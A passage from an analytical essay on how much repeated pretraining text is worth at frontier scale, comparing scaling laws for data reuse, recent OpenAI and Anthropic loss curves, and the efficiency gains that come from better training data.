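where K is the number of useful passes. This corresponds to the case that mathematicians call strongly convex, in which the learner makes steady progress on every feature. Language is closer to Yan's other case, in which the frequencies of features follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, so that a few are common and most are rare. Rare features take much longer to learn. The unfinished part then shrinks as a power of the number of passes, and the useful number of passes grows as a power of n.

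The difference between the two cases is large at frontier scale. In Yan's language-model runs, repeated text was worth three quarters as much as fresh text at about 4 passes on a corpus of 0.2 billion tokens, and at about 6 passes on 2 billion. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens is 10,000 times larger than the 2-billion-token one.

| How the number of passes grows with the corpus | Passes at 20 trillion tokens |
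|---|---|
| In proportion to the logarithm of corpus size | about 9 |
| By two passes for each tenfold increase | about 14 |
| By half for each tenfold increase | about 30 |
| Compute-Data law, for a trillion parameters | 1.6 |

The three upper rows are rough extrapolations from one model size, 0.3 billion parameters, and the theory does not determine which is right. It also assumes that samples are independent, though tokens within a document are not, and that the learning rate does not decay.

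Experiments that enlarge model and corpus together also disagree. Qin's team found that the ceiling falls with scale, while in Chai and Xiong's runs on web text the best number of passes stayed near four up to 1.2 billion parameters. If that pattern held to a trillion parameters, four passes would still be reasonable. Part of the fall in Qin's runs may come from their large batches, which could have inflated the value of repeats on small corpora. If so, extrapolating the decline to larger runs would overstate it.

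This evidence suggests that the Compute-Data ceiling of 0.19 is too low at frontier scale. It also does not support the fixed discount's ceiling of 8 to 24 corpora, because a constant ceiling fitted repeated runs poorly even at small scale.

### Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Laboratories that have trained models at this scale could settle much of the question, and two of them recently published part of their records. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of the company's base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further) from GPT-3.5 onward. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and use it to set shared safety limits. The chart shows log-perplexity, which is the loss itself (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

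*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports two straight lines that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted to the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

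A scaling law with fixed constants predicts the opposite pattern if compute grows at a steady rate. Under the one-pass law with fresh text, growing compute fivefold a year removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor each year. Starting from the trillion-parameter run, the loss would fall by 0.015 nats in the first year and 0.011 in the second. At METR's faster rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 nats between February and November 2026. That is more than the total loss above the floor in any of the fits for a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens.

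This does not refute the laws, because their constants describe web text and OpenAI measured loss on code. A developer can lower the loss on code by putting more code into the training mix, without changing the model size, the compute or the number of tokens. Raschka mentions the share of code among the things that laboratories still have to work out. The comparison shows, however, that extra compute alone cannot explain the recent fall in loss if constants like those fitted to web text apply.

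Several explanations remain open:

- OpenAI may have scaled up its pretraining after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to do so for two years and then applied two years of research at about the time of the break. The author, who writes under a pseudonym, offers this as the explanation that others must beat, without claiming that it is certain.
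- The measurement may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If a token covers more text, the loss per token is higher for an equally good model, so an uncorrected chart would hide progress made around that time and flatten the early part of the curve. The held-out set is also small.
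- Better training text, a better recipe or more passes may have lowered the loss at the same compute.

Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. He doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but does not rule it out.

Anthropic responded on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper. 机器之心 reports that the curve starts with Claude 1 and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which has a markedly lower loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Kaplan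 writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which supports using it as the target for planning a run. This forecast does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows.

### What the curves would need to include

To test a law of reuse, an outsider has to know N, U, the number of passes and the training recipe for each model. Neither company published these, and they can't be determined from compute alone, even where a rough compute figure is public. For example, the three runs in the table would each use 10^26 operations.

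| Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes | Tokens per parameter, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1 | 20 |
| 910 billion | 4.6 trillion | 4 | 20 |
| 91 billion | 183 trillion | 1 | 2,000 |

The Compute-Data law predicts that the run with four passes has a loss 0.017 nats higher than the run with fresh text, while Muennighoff's law with the 2023 constants predicts a difference of 0.003 nats. A laboratory that had trained both models could tell which law is closer, but readers can't tell from the published curves, because the loss of a single model with an unknown number of passes is consistent with either law.

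The loss floor, E, for OpenAI's code is also unknown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this among four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises, along with that of comparing laboratories. In the fits to web text, E ranges from 1.35 to 1.90, a spread several times larger than the combined contribution of model size and data to the loss at a trillion parameters. Without a floor for OpenAI's code, nobody can convert a fall in loss into the share of the remaining loss above the floor that a developer has removed, which is what a scaling law describes.

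Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. This would help separate faster growth in compute from better use of it, but it would not distinguish compute spent on repeated passes from compute spent on fresh text. The most informative disclosure would be a pair of runs that differ only in whether the model reads new or repeated text. The pair need not be as large as the biggest run, since even at 50 billion parameters it would extend the published evidence on reuse about sixfold in model size. The differences to be measured are a few thousandths to a few hundredths of a nat, so the laboratory would also have to report how much the loss varies between identical runs. That variation was about 0.002 nats in Lovelace's repeated configurations, small enough to tell most of the laws apart.

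### Progress from better text

All the laws treat the corpus as fixed in quality as well as size, but in practice developers keep improving it. Patel and Han tried to measure how much this has contributed since 2019. For each year up to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public corpus typical of that year, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to heavily filtered crawls of the whole web. Because the training text differed, they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

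They found that better data had made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient over the six years, or about 1.5 times a year, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 1.24 times a year. The two gains were mostly independent, since the sum of their effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

If a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency carried over to a trillion-parameter run, it would be worth about 0.022 nats under the one-pass law, more than unlimited reuse gives under any of the fits in the table above. The assumption is doubtful, because Patel and Han's largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute of such a run. They suggest that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also point out that the main value of model improvements may have been to make very large runs possible,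 a benefit that would not show up in a comparison at 10^19 operations. Using benchmark scores instead of loss also adds noise.

Stricter filtering leaves fewer unique tokens, so how strict a developer should be depends on the value of reusing them. Suppose a developer keeps only the best tenth of a 20-trillion-token corpus for a trillion-parameter model. Under the Compute-Data law, the ceiling for the remaining 2 trillion tokens is 0.50, so no number of passes makes them worth more than 3 trillion fresh ones. With a fixed ceiling of 7.8, repeating them many times is worth nearly 18 trillion fresh tokens, close to the 20 trillion in a single pass over the whole corpus. Patel and Han side with the more pessimistic view, writing that dozens of passes over aggressively filtered text work worse than a larger corpus of lower average quality. Sedova's small-scale experiments, in which a looser filter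 beat repeating the top 1 percent of web pages, support this view.
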